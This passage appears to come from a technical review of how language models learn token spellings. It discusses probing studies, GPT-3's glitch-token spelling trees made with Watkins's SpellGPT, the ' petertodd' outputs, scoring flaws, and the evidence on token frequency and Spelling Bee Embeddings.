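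Hiraoka and Inui's probes showed a much larger advantage for the first letter. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes only had to detect whether a letter was somewhere in the token, while Hiraoka and Inui's had to identify the letter in a given position. A model might learn from alphabetical lists that a word starts with T, but learn which letters the word contains mainly from other sources. None of these studies measured how much a model learns from lists, rhymes or spelled-out words.

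### When spelling appears in training

Sato and Sasano also ran their probes on copies of the models saved during training. For the small GPT-style model, accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent at the first of five checkpoints to 66.7 per cent by the end. For a smaller model of another type, it rose from 55.2 to 60.8 per cent, with most of the gain in the first half. Letter information therefore enters the embeddings early and builds up gradually.

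A model may learn a token's spelling long before it can use that information. Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained models on 19 artificial tasks that require reasoning about individual letters, and found that the models acquired this ability suddenly and only late in training. They explain the timing with percolation models, in which connections form at random between many points and, past a certain density, most of the points abruptly join into one large group.

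Models may learn spelling late because letters contribute little to predicting ordinary text. Itzhak and Levy tested this by training a set of embeddings to encode spelling before training the rest of the model. A newly trained probe could spell 93.5 per cent of unseen tokens from these embeddings. They then trained one RoBERTa model starting from these embeddings and another starting from random ones. After the first 1,000 steps, the two models' losses on new text never differed by more than 0.01. Rabe and colleagues' gains from adding spelling to the input were on questions about letters, which are rare in ordinary text.

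## What happens when a model is asked to spell a glitch token

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat glitch tokens, it sometimes answered in capital letters joined by hyphens, although none of their prompts mentioned spelling. At higher temperatures, the same token produced many different spellings, which often shared their first one to three letters. The model spelled 84 per cent of ordinary tokens correctly on request, so Watkins asked it to spell the glitch tokens as well. *The “spelling miracle”* reports the results.

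### How SpellGPT builds a spelling tree

A spelling produced at temperature 0 doesn't show whether each letter had a probability of 95 per cent or 15. Watkins's SpellGPT shows the other letters the model could have produced. Its standard prompt asks the model to spell a string in capital letters, separated by hyphens. The program records the probabilities of the most likely first letters, then adds each of them to the prompt in turn and records the probabilities of the letters that could follow.

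To keep the tree small, the program allows at most five branches at each point and drops a branch once the product of its letter probabilities falls below 0.01. When Watkins surveyed glitch tokens, he also stopped each branch at 12 characters.

Suppose the model gives N a probability of 0.6 as the first letter and P a probability of 0.2. After N, it gives A 0.5 and O 0.3. After P, it gives E 0.4. The tree then has the branches N-A (0.30), N-O (0.18) and P-E (0.08). If T follows N-O with a probability of 0.05, N-O-T has a probability of 0.009 and disappears from the tree.

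The 0.01 limit affects which strings can appear in the trees. If each letter has a probability of 0.5, a branch stays above the limit for six letters and is cut at the seventh. A 12-letter branch needs an average of about 0.68 per letter. A long common word can easily reach this because its remaining letters are nearly certain after the first few. An unfamiliar name, which the model spells with less certainty, usually can't. The trees therefore show more English words, and fewer long garbled strings, than the model would produce if it wrote freely.

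### The results for 124 glitch tokens

Watkins ran SpellGPT on 124 tokens that GPT-3 had mishandled when asked to repeat them. Because he didn't select them for spelling failures, this test avoids the circularity of Li and colleagues' lists, where a token counted as a glitch token if a model failed to spell it. Of Watkins's 124 tokens, 67 contain only Roman letters, with or without a leading space. The other 57 contain something else, such as the Japanese word for "Zeus" or a row of hyphens.

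| Tokens | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 124 | The likeliest first letter is I | 25% |
| 67 made of Roman letters | The likeliest first letter is correct | 20% |
| 57 others | The tree has an A-B-C-D-E-F branch | 32% |
| 57 others | The tree has an A-Z-A-Z branch | 18% |
| 57 others | The tree has an L-O-L-O branch | 18% |
| 57 others | The tree has an H-I-J-K-L branch | 9% |

The last four rows can overlap, because one tree may contain several of these branches.

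These 57 tokens are rows of hyphens with no letters to spell, so they show what the model writes when the string gives it little information. It often wrote the alphabet or a short repeating pattern, which are the easiest sequences of single letters to continue.

The most common letter sequences across the trees were T-H-E, I-N-T-E-R and I-L-L-O-V-E, with 29 appearances each. T-H-I-S-I-S and I-N-D-E-P-E-N-D-E-N-T had 23 each, and U-N-I-T-E-D-S-T-A-T-E and O-N-E-T-W-O had 16. Half of the 22 sequences that Watkins lists begin with I. S-T-R-I-N-G, which appeared 14 times, and S-P-E-L-L, which appeared 12 times, probably come from the prompt, which contains the words "string" and "spell". The model had made a similar mistake with an ordinary token when it copied the example word " table" as its spelling of "ktop".

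These counts come without matching counts for ordinary tokens. The trees for " cheese" or " sediment" might also occasionally contain a weak I-N-T-E-R branch. But an ordinary token usually has one strong branch that spells it, and any branches for common English strings would be much weaker.

### Are the correct first letters luck?

The model's most likely first letter was right for about 13 of the 67 alphabetic glitch tokens, or 20 per cent. For ordinary tokens it must have been right at least 84 per cent of the time, since every correct spelling starts with the correct letter. So the model has far less information about how glitch tokens are spelled, but the 20 per cent could still reflect some.

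If the model picked one of the 26 letters at random, it would be right for two or three of the 67 tokens on average, and the chance of getting 13 or more right would be about one in 700,000. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because the model doesn't pick letters evenly and the tokens' first letters aren't spread evenly either.

Another simple strategy is to answer "I" every time, since that was the model's favourite letter. Watkins names 23 of the 67 alphabetic tokens, and only "isSpecialOrderable" begins with I. If those 23 are typical, always answering "I" would be right for about three of the 67. For this strategy to match the model's score, 12 of the 44 tokens he doesn't name would have to begin with I, which seems unlikely. The model's habit of starting with I therefore probably lowered its score.

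Always answering "S" would be right for 26 per cent of the 23 named tokens, because six of them begin with S, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " Skydragon" and "StreamerBot". The model didn't use this strategy, but it would score above 20 per cent, so 20 per cent is not in itself a high score on this list.

A fairer comparison keeps the mix of letters the model wrote but assigns them to tokens at random. If the model answered "I" for a quarter of the alphabetic tokens, and its other answers followed the same mix of first letters as the 23 named tokens, it would get seven or eight of the 67 right on average, and 13 or more about 3 per cent of the time. This makes it likely that the model had some information about some of the first letters. However, the estimate depends on 23 tokens that Watkins picked because their outputs interested him, so they may not be typical. Anyone with the full set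 of trees could do a better calculation by shuffling the 67 real answers among the tokens and counting the matches.

### Letters from the meaning

A few trees contain a word connected with the token. The tree for " gmaxwell", the username of the developer Greg Maxwell, has a strong G-R-E-G branch. "gmaxwell" has no R, so the branch can't have come from the token's letters. The username presumably appeared near his first name in the training data. This fits the word-association test in which a later GPT-3 model connected " gmaxwell" with Bitcoin.

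The tree for " Dragonbound", a token from the game Puzzle & Dragons, has branches that spell "demon", "devil" and "dinosaur". All three have the right first letter but the wrong second letter. Watkins suggests that they reflect associations with monsters and reptiles. He had earlier asked the same model to repeat " Dragonbound", and it wrote "Deity", which also begins with D and suits a fantasy game. Two different prompts produced the right first letter and a plausible theme, which makes coincidence less likely. But many English words begin with D-E or D-I, and the trees for other tokens beginning with D would show whether D-E-M-O-N is specific to this token.

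Watkins's third example is weaker. The token consists of two Japanese characters, which he traces to a racehorse's name that people write in a mixture of Japanese and English. The token's tree has an E-N-G-L-I-S-H branch, but a model asked to spell Japanese characters in capital letters could easily write "English" without knowing about the horse.

A misspelling can also be nearly right. The model couldn't spell " Leilan", but its common attempts included LIANNA, LIANIA and LEIRAN, the last of which has one wrong letter.

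Other trees are full of strings that look like names. The tree for " TheNitromeFan" includes ROLLINSON, ROLLERSON and ROBERTLO, and the tree for " RandomRedditorWithNo" includes SANKEI and NAKIMA. The tree for " strutConnector" has CAIN, CARR, CATER and CATON, which all begin with C, as does "Connector". This is weak evidence that the model knows the string, because with dozens of branches and such long strings, matches like this will turn up by chance.

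### How a spelling turns into a sentence

The most famous output of this kind came from a request that didn't mention spelling. In January 2023 Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " petertodd", dropping his usual polite wording and ending with "immediately!" The model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" with hyphens between the letters. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) notes that the same wording produced nothing remarkable for any other glitch token.

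A spelling tree shows where such a sentence can start. With SpellGPT's standard prompt, N is by far the most likely first letter for " petertodd", and N-A-T is the most likely continuation. A slightly different prompt makes N-O about as likely as any other second step, and N-O usually leads to N-O-T. Up to this point, Watkins suggests, the model may be making a poor attempt at spelling a token it has learned little about. But English words and sentences often begin with "not", so once those three letters are in the text, the model has a new and easier way to continue.

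Watkins compares this to finding a spelling exercise on a classroom blackboard that asks for the surname of Facebook's founder. If the line below it reads Z-U-C-H-A, someone has misspelled "Zuckerberg", and the natural continuation is B-E-R-G. If it starts with an insult spelled out in the same format, a pupil is mocking the exercise, and the natural continuation is the rest of the insult. He calls this the "Bart Simpson effect", or context feedback, because each new letter of a message makes it more likely that the earlier letters were part of a message rather than an attempt at spelling.

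A small calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that only one in 50 texts that begin with a spelling request continues with a message instead of a spelling, which gives odds of 1 to 49, and that each of the letters N, O, T and H is four times as likely in a message as in a failed spelling. Each letter multiplies the odds by four, so after four letters they are 256 to 49, and the probability of a message has risen from 2 to 84 per cent. Nobody has shown that GPT-3 calculates such odds internally, but a program that predicts text well has to behave roughly as if it did.

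Ordinary tokens rarely cause this. After C-H-E-E, the token " cheese" makes S-E nearly certain, and no common message begins with those letters. A glitch token's vector gives much weaker guidance about the next letter, so the letters already written have more influence. Some misspellings of ordinary tokens drift into another word for the same reason, as when " redundancy" became REDUCATION.

Watkins tested the idea on the ordinary token " Nixon". Asked to spell it, the model produced attempts such as NICKSON. He then added the letters I-R-E-P-R-E-S-E-N-T to the end of the prompt, as if the model had already begun a sentence. The model continued letter by letter, producing an ungrammatical text that mentioned the Seventies, the Cold War and the end of the world. The change from spelling to sentences therefore requires only an opening that looks like a sentence, which a glitch token makes the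 model more likely to write unprompted.

The content of the sentence comes partly from the prompt. When Watkins put N-O-T-H-I-N-G after a request to spell " petertodd", the model's answer at temperature 0 was "NOTHING IS SAFER THAN MAKING THIS STRING LONGER THAN MAKING THIS STRING SHORTER". The sentence is about a string because the prompt was about a string. Given a different prompt about " petertodd", the model wrote that no one knows what is going on in "the middle letters of the middle letters" and kept repeating that phrase. The word "letters" may come from Watkins's requests for spellings in capital letters.

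The spelling format doesn't explain the preference for the letter N, which also appeared in answers that weren't spelled out. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta what it could tell him about the string " petertodd", it often treated the string as a different word, such as "nationalism", "nebulous", "neutrino" or "nanometre". The model's word associations for the token included "nihilist" and "nefarious". Watkins describes the spellings as the result of competing semantic and phonetic forces. For example, the model often produced a racial slur that begins with N, which he attributes to the preference for N combined with the token's associations with bigotry and offensive language.

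The famous sentence also depended on small differences between token scores at a few points. When Watkins repeated the request at the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the model, he got other endings. After N-O-T-H-I-N-G-I-S-F-A-I-R, the letters E and I had almost the same score, and which one ranked first varied from run to run. He could still reproduce the original sentence by usually choosing the highest-scoring token and occasionally one of the next few.

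### A score that favours long texts

To continue a spelling past the first dozen letters, a SpellGPT user picks a branch, adds it to the prompt and lets the program draw the next tree. Watkins wanted a number that would show how plausible the finished text was to the model. A user who keeps choosing unlikely branches can make the model write almost anything, and the number was meant to expose this. He called it the normalised cumulative probability:

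score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n letters when each was added. The formula takes their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. Without the root, every long text would have a tiny value, because each extra letter multiplies the product by a number below one. Even 50 letters with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of only 0.5 per cent.

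A reader of the post pointed out the flaw. Suppose that there is a minute chance that the model spells " Kanye" by writing out the entire Gettysburg Address. The first few letters would be very unlikely, but after that nearly every letter would be almost certain, because the text is so well known. The score would be high although the text as a whole is absurdly unlikely. Three made-up cases show the size of the effect:

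| Letters | Probability of the whole text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five letters at 0.6 each | 7.8% | 0.60 |
| One letter at 0.02, then 49 at 0.9 | 0.011% | 0.83 |
| 48 letters, with every eighth at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9 | about 1 in 80 million | 0.68 |

In the second case, one very unlikely first letter has almost no effect on the score, because the other 49 letters outweigh it. The five-letter text is nearly 700 times more probable, yet it scores lower. The third case is closer to what a user does. The user picks a 10 per cent branch about once per word and lets the model finish the word. The result still scores better than the five-letter text, although the user has steered the whole sentence.

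Watkins accepted the objection. He replied that the score is useful for short outputs, but that long ones get into a "probabilistic groove" that inflates it, and that it approaches 1 when the model gets stuck in a loop. Loops therefore get the highest scores, although they are the least interesting outputs.

Another way to measure a glitch token's influence would be to score the same text twice, once with the glitch token in the prompt and once with an ordinary token in its place:

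D = Σ log p(letter i | glitch token) − Σ log p(letter i | ordinary token)

Predictable letters in the middle of a word would have nearly the same probability in both sums and cancel out. If D is close to zero, the glitch token had little effect on how likely the text was. If D is large, the token made the text more likely, no matter who chose the branches. OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest-scoring tokens at each step, so for GPT-3 many of the terms in the sums would have been missing.

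### The dispute over what the outputs mean

Before building SpellGPT, Watkins generated many spellings at a temperature of about 0.7 and began to feel that some glitch tokens had distinctive "characters" or "atmospheres". SpellGPT let him produce longer texts. One for " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins "I cannot play this game now" and includes a complaint about being lonely. One for "catentry" includes the claim that cats and dogs are "the best people in this world". The texts for " petertodd" tend to be bleak or abusive.

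He also gave the strongest reasons for doubting these results. He warned of pareidolia, or seeing patterns that aren't there. He had typed the opening letters of the texts himself. At each round he tried to follow the most likely branch, but he avoided loops, gibberish and "bland generalities", and chose what seemed most interesting from the branches that were left. This would keep bland text out of the collection even if the model often wrote it when left alone. He described the results as joint work by GPT-3 and the user, in which it is hard to tell who contributed what, and compared them to poems made from fridge magnets.

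Others read more meaning into GPT-3's behaviour. According to Watkins, a theology blog compared the model's evasions, insults and religious language to the defence mechanisms of traumatised patients. Watkins himself likened the spelling to a prudish person spelling out an obscene word to avoid saying it. Both comparisons assume that the model recognises the word and avoids it. But the model spelled ordinary tokens in the same format when asked, and it often failed to identify the glitch token. Unlike a person spelling out an obscene word, it also got the letters wrong.

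One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the token's vector happens to lie near something that makes the first couple of output tokens fairly consistent, after which the model has little context and simply continues its own text. This explains why the first letters of a spelling were often the same while the later ones varied, and why the sentences reused words from the prompt. It doesn't explain why the vector is near one thing and not another. The outputs G-R-E-G for " gmaxwell" and "Deity" for " Dragonbound" suggest that real associations from training are involved.

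In reply to the general charge of randomness, Watkins said the outputs "aren't just random", and he is probably right about the first few letters. The preference for N after " petertodd" appeared in repetition, spelling and ordinary answers, and no user chose it. The long sentences are much weaker evidence, because the user's choices, the prompt and the rules of English also shape them. Selecting the branches automatically would remove the user's influence. Watkins named that as the next step in 2023, but he still needed a way to filter out loops, gibberish and bland text without a human.

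### Other prompts and other models

Rewording the prompt changes the tree. Watkins found these differences noticeable but usually subtle, like the shift from N-A-T to N-O-T for " petertodd". Switching models has a much larger effect. The smaller GPT-3 model curie-instruct-beta, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, produced radically different spellings from davinci-instruct-beta and tended to begin " petertodd" with the correct letter, P.

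Both models used the same vocabulary, so the difference must come from their training or their size. The bleak N-sentences are therefore specific to one model, not to the token. Larger models usually spell better, but on this token the smaller one did better, at least on the first letter. One case can't show a trend, but it is a reason not to treat the davinci trees as the definitive spelling of a glitch token.

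GPT-4's answers for " davidjl" keep some of the letters. Willison reported the strings "jndl", "jspb" and "JDL". All three begin with J rather than D, and two contain the J, D and L of the username. GPT-4 gave these answers when asked to repeat or otherwise process the string, so they aren't directly comparable with Watkins's trees. Three strings are also too few to show whether GPT-4 knew the letters or matched them by chance.

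OpenAI has retired the original models, so nobody can extend this work on them. Researchers also lack GPT-3's embeddings, so they can't compare the trees with the vectors that produced them. Open models would allow both, and would give the probability of every letter instead of the top five, but they may not have the same faults. In the discussion under *The “spelling miracle”*, one participant found similar behaviour in GPT-2 for "GoldMagikarp", but also found that GPT-2 associated " petertodd" with cryptocurrency quite well.

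## How spelling depends on how often a token was seen

A simple explanation for the garbled spellings is that a language model learns a token's letters gradually, a little each time the token appears in training. Glitch tokens, most of which appeared rarely, would then be the extreme case of a pattern that runs through the whole vocabulary. If this hypothesis is right, spelling should break down in a particular order as the number of appearances falls:

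1. The model no longer spells the whole token correctly.
2. It gets letters in the middle wrong but still gets the first letter right.
3. It gets the first letter wrong too.
4. Its answer no longer depends on the token, and it writes letter strings that are common in general.

Accuracy on whole spellings falls faster than accuracy on single letters, because a spelling is correct only if every letter is. Suppose a model gets each letter of an eight-letter token right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then spells the whole token correctly 85 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per letter, that falls to 43 per cent, and at 70 per cent, to 6 per cent. A modest loss of letter knowledge can therefore cause a large drop in correct spellings, and the drop doesn't show which letters the model lost.

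### Three studies that disagree

Three studies compare letter knowledge with token frequency. Itzhak and Levy trained probes on embeddings, as did Kaushal and Mahowald. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) questioned the models directly in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*

| Study | Model | Task | Result for rarer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | RoBERTa-Large | A probe spells the token from its embedding | Worse |
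| Kaushal and Mahowald | GPT-J | A probe detects whether the token contains a given letter | Slightly better |
| Fu and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-4o | The model counts every letter in a word | Slightly worse |

Itzhak and Levy ranked RoBERTa-Large's tokens by how often they occurred in its training text and divided them into five groups of 10,000. Their probe spelled frequent tokens better than rare ones, even after they removed similar words from the probe's training set. They didn't calculate how steeply spelling accuracy rose with frequency.

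This is the clearest support for the hypothesis, but frequent tokens also tend to be short, and short tokens are easier to spell. Itzhak and Levy say they can't tell whether frequency or length matters more. Their groups are also too broad to isolate glitch tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer is based on GPT-2's, so its vocabulary should contain the same odd strings. But the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins called "truly weird" make up about 0.25% of that vocabulary, so a random test set of 1,000 tokens would contain two or three of them.

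Kaushal and Mahowald wanted to know whether models memorise letters only for very common tokens such as "the", which writers occasionally print with spaces between the letters. If so, their probe should have done worse on rare tokens. It did slightly better on them, and its score fell by roughly one percentage point for each unit of log frequency (slope −0.013). The p-value of 0.05 is borderline, and frequency seems to have made little difference.

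Token length may account for part of the disagreement. When Sato and Sasano sorted the tokens of their small GPT-style model by length, letter probes were right 80.4 per cent of the time on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 per cent of the time on tokens of seven or more. If length is linked to frequency, a gap this large could create, hide or reverse an apparent effect of frequency. None of the three studies compared rare and frequent tokens of the same length.

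Following one set of tokens through training avoids this problem, because each token keeps its length and letters while the number of times it has been seen grows. Sato and Sasano's model was trained on about 13.1 billion tokens, an average of 260,000 per vocabulary entry. Its letter probes gained about five points during training, so knowledge of letters grew with more text, but slowly. The rest of the network was also improving, so the rise can't be credited to the tokens' own appearances alone.

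### What the letter-counting study tested

According to Rabe and colleagues, Fu and colleagues suggest that spelling problems are unrelated to how often a word occurs in the training data. Fu and colleagues drew 10,000 words at random from a public list of about 333,000, with frequencies from a trillion-word collection of text. They showed each model the letter counts for "strawberry", asked it to count every letter in another word, and counted the word as an error if any letter count was wrong. GPT-4o got 17 per cent of the words wrong, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters got 63 to 74 per cent wrong.

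They tested word frequency and token frequency separately, using the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between word frequency and errors ranged from −0.05 to 0.02. The correlation between the average frequency of a word's tokens and errors was negative in all eight models, from −0.08 in GPT-4o mini to −0.15 in Mistral 7B, so words made of more common tokens tended to have slightly fewer errors.

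Fu and colleagues treat both results as close to zero and conclude that frequency has no impact. The correlation for tokens is small, since even −0.15 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the rankings. But in a sample of 10,000 words, chance would rarely produce a correlation stronger than ±0.02. The correlation is in the hypothesized direction and is probably real, though length could explain it, because longer words had many more errors and longer tokens tend to be rarer.

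Word frequency is a poor measure of how often a model saw a token in training, because a tokenizer splits a rare word into several common tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" this way. Word lists also contain few under-trained tokens, because many of these are usernames or fragments of code. The weak correlations therefore describe well-trained tokens and may not hold for tokens that rarely appeared in training.

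Counting also tests more than letter knowledge. Errors correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters in the word (0.45 to 0.72). The models seldom reported letters that weren't there, and they did much better on letters that occur once than on letters that occur several times. When a letter occurred twice, it mattered little whether both copies were in the same token. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the letters but can't count them. If the models already recognise the letters in these words, more exposure can't improve their recognition much, so the correlation between exposure and errors would be close to zero even if the models couldn't spell rare tokens at all.

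The frequency of individual letters is a separate question. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports that models counted rare letters such as Z in long strings more accurately than common ones such as E. It suggests that a rarer token's embedding contains less information, which makes the token easier for attention to pick out. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern within words, which they attribute to common letters being more likely to occur twice in a word. Neither result applies to glitch tokens, because even Z is a common token compared with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

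### Which letters go first

Models seem to spell the middle of a word less reliably than its start. The four models in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* did worse with each later letter, though all of them still got the fifth letter right more than 70 per cent of the time. Amber spelled far fewer whole tokens correctly than Llama 3 but did almost as well on the first letter, so weaker spelling affects the later letters most.

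However, exposure doesn't explain that difference between models. Amber has the smallest vocabulary of the four, so its tokens should on average appear more often in ordinary text than those of the other three, but it was still the worst at spelling.

Scoring by position can also exaggerate errors in later letters. GPT-3 spelled " sediment" as SEDMENT, leaving out the I. A program that compares the two spellings position by position would mark everything after the D as wrong. Counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the spelling would be fairer.

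Itzhak and Levy's published probe errors show the same tendency. Of the 20 errors they list for their RoBERTa probe, 19 are for tokens made of letters. The probe got the first letter right in 12 of these and the last letter right in nine. It spelled "Catholic" as "Cravital" and " prolific" as "promistic". So a probe can often recover the first letter when it can't recover the whole spelling. The list is short and isn't sorted by frequency, but it fits the predicted order.

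Merge fragments don't fit this hypothesis. They are probably rare outside their longer words, so the hypothesis predicts that the first letter should be the last one a model gets wrong. But when GPT-3 spelled "pected" as E-X-P-E-C-T, it got the first letter wrong and still wrote P-E-C-T in the right order. A model's spelling errors therefore depend on what it learned about a token as well as on how often it saw the token.

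Spelling errors also occur with common words. *The “spelling miracle”* lists " Kevin" as K-E-N-N-I and "Memory" as M-E-M-O-R-I among GPT-3's mistakes.

The fourth prediction, that a model with no information writes common letter strings, has better support. Itzhak and Levy's control probe, which was trained on random vectors, never spelled a token correctly. It wrote plausible-looking strings such as " fomparing", " tonversal" and " budiance", along with real words such as " seasons". The made-up strings resemble the invented surnames in GPT-3's spelling tree for " TheNitromeFan".

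The control also wrote a different string for each token in the published list, although its vectors contained no information about the tokens' letters. An arbitrary vector is enough to make a speller write one string rather than another, so GPT-3's different spellings for different glitch tokens aren't evidence that it knew anything about their letters. The spellings would be evidence if they matched their own tokens better than they matched other tokens, but GPT-3's first letters did so only weakly.

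### What an appearance has to contain

A model can learn a token's letters from an appearance of that token only if something in the surrounding text depends on those letters. Sato and Sasano's probes found no letter knowledge when each whole word had a fixed random string, because nothing in the text connected a word's use with its letters.

Their experiment with random letters and a hand-written tokenizer shows which letters a model can infer from neighbouring tokens. The tokens had one to three letters, and the only clue to them was where the tokenizer cut each string. For tokens that begin with a space, the probes' accuracy depended heavily on the letter's position:

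| Position of the letter | Tokens with a space in front | Tokens without a space |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49.8% | 73.8% |
| Second | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Third | 90.6% | 72.5% |

The third letter of these tokens is next to the following token, so it influences where the tokenizer splits the text. The first letter doesn't, because this tokenizer always starts by joining it to the preceding space. In this experiment the first letter was the hardest to learn, the opposite of what happens in ordinary models. Ordinary models must therefore learn first letters largely from other clues, perhaps including alphabetical lists.

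A username in a counting thread offers almost none of these clues. Forum software prints " TheNitromeFan" with the same spelling next to each of the user's posts. People don't add endings to it and rarely misspell it, so the tokenizer rarely splits it differently. It usually has spaces or punctuation on both sides, so it isn't joined to other word pieces. The nearby text is mostly numbers. A model could see the name thousands of times in training and learn to associate it with Reddit and numbers without learning its spelling.

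A model may learn what a name is associated with without learning how to write it. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and why GPT-3 tended to spell " gmaxwell" as G-R-E-G.

A rare token can also appear in contexts that help a model learn its spelling. Most of the 13 occurrences of " practition" in OpenWebText are misspellings or broken words, where the next token depends on the letters. A model might learn more about spelling from 13 such occurrences than from thousands of identical ones. If so, token frequency is only a rough measure of how much useful evidence the model saw. Spelling could improve quickly over the first informative occurrences and then level off, which would fit the nearly flat slope that Kaushal and Mahowald found.

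### Giving the model the letters

Rabe and colleagues removed the need to learn spelling from exposure. Their method, Spelling Bee Embeddings, computes the input vector for a token as

e = ½ · (e_token + e_bytes)

where e_token is the token's own learned vector and e_bytes is a scaled sum of the vectors for its first 16 bytes, each adjusted for its position. There are only 256 byte vectors and the whole vocabulary shares them, so every token in the text helps to train them. Even a token that never occurred in training would therefore have an input vector that depends on its letters. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 18 bytes long including the space, so only the final "rp" would be missing.

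This method more than doubled the largest model's accuracy at counting letters. Rabe and colleagues tested common English words and a longer word list, so the gain shows that ordinary training hadn't given the model full use of the letters even in fairly normal words. They didn't test under-trained tokens separately, so the result doesn't show how much the method helps with those.

They also changed parts of the method and measured the largest model's loss on unseen text, where lower is better:

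| What the model received as input | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary token vectors | 2.912 |
| Token vectors plus spelling | 2.897 |
| Token vectors plus spelling, without letter order | 2.899 |
| Token vectors plus another token's spelling, chosen at random | 2.901 |
| Token vectors plus the first character only | 2.907 |
| Token vectors plus one vector shared by all tokens | 2.912 |
| Spelling only | 2.915 |

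The shared vector was meant to help rare tokens, whose own vectors are seldom updated in training. With it, the loss stayed at 2.912 in the largest model and didn't improve in one about half that size, though it did in some smaller models. These results don't show that rare tokens need no help, because rare tokens contribute almost nothing to the average loss over ordinary text. If a vocabulary had 1,000 under-trained tokens, each making up one ten-millionth of the text, together they would account for one token in 10,000. Even if the shared vector lowered the loss by 10 on each of them, the average would fall by only 0.001. A shared vector also has no information about any particular token's letters, so it couldn't teach a model to spell.

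Most of the improvement in loss doesn't depend on correct spelling. Giving each token the spelling of a random other token still improved loss by 0.011, compared with 0.015 for the correct spellings. This may be because even a wrong spelling gives each token a fixed combination of well-trained vectors, which could help the network tell unseen tokens apart. That would help it repeat an unseen token but not spell it. The improvement in letter counting is harder to explain this way because counting requires the right letters, but Rabe and colleagues report counting scores only for the version with correct spelling.

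The model that received only the spelling did almost as well as the ordinary one, with 154 million fewer parameters. If a model can do nearly as well without individual token vectors, a token's under-training might matter much less in a model that receives the letters directly. But the method changes only the input. The token's output embedding would still have had its usual training, so the model might spell " SolidGoldMagikarp" correctly and still fail to write it as a single token.

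In a smaller model, adding the spelling lowered the loss by 0.025 with the standard amount of training text and still lowered it by 0.021 with ten times as much. If exposure alone soon gave models all the spelling they could use, this advantage should have shrunk more. But the random spellings also lowered the loss, so only part of the advantage can come from knowing the letters.

### Confounds in the glitch-token evidence

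The hypothesis came from comparing GPT-3's 84 per cent accuracy on ordinary tokens with its 20 per cent accuracy on the first letters of glitch tokens. Glitch tokens differ from ordinary ones in several ways besides frequency.

OpenAI never published GPT-3's training text, so outsiders can't count how often its tokens occurred. OpenWebText approximates GPT-2's training data and is a poorer match for GPT-3's. Watkins also chose his glitch tokens because GPT-3 failed to repeat them, so his sample leaves out any rare tokens that the model repeated correctly and may include common ones that failed for another reason.

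Watkins also tested the two kinds of token differently. He gave a worked example and scored the whole spelling for ordinary tokens, but gave no example and scored only the first letter for glitch tokens. He made trees for the 80 ordinary tokens that the model had misspelled but not for the 420 it had spelled correctly, so the glitch trees can't be compared with a complete set of ordinary trees.

Many glitch tokens are unusual strings that would be hard to spell even after plenty of training. Names from computer code such as "isSpecialOrderable" are long and have capitals in the middle. GPT-3 spelled " OpenGL", the name of a widely used graphics standard, as O-G-L-L-P-N when the example was " table" and as G-L-O-P-H-L when it was "crush". Watkins suspected that the mix of capitals and small letters was also why "ById" came out as I-D-I. A fair comparison would need ordinary tokens with the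 same lengths and patterns of capitals.

Instruction training could also have changed how davinci-instruct-beta responds to an unfamiliar token without changing what it has learned about the letters. OpenAI trained the model on requests and answers after its general training. Testing the same prompts on a model before and after instruction training would separate the two effects.

An open model with published token counts would allow a much cleaner test. A researcher could group OLMo v1.7's tokens by Land and Bartolo's counts, match the groups for token length and capitalization, and use the same prompt to ask for each spelling. The sample would have to include rare tokens that the model can repeat correctly. Shuffling the answers within each group would show how many first letters match by chance, and accuracy above that level would reflect knowledge of the tokens' spelling.
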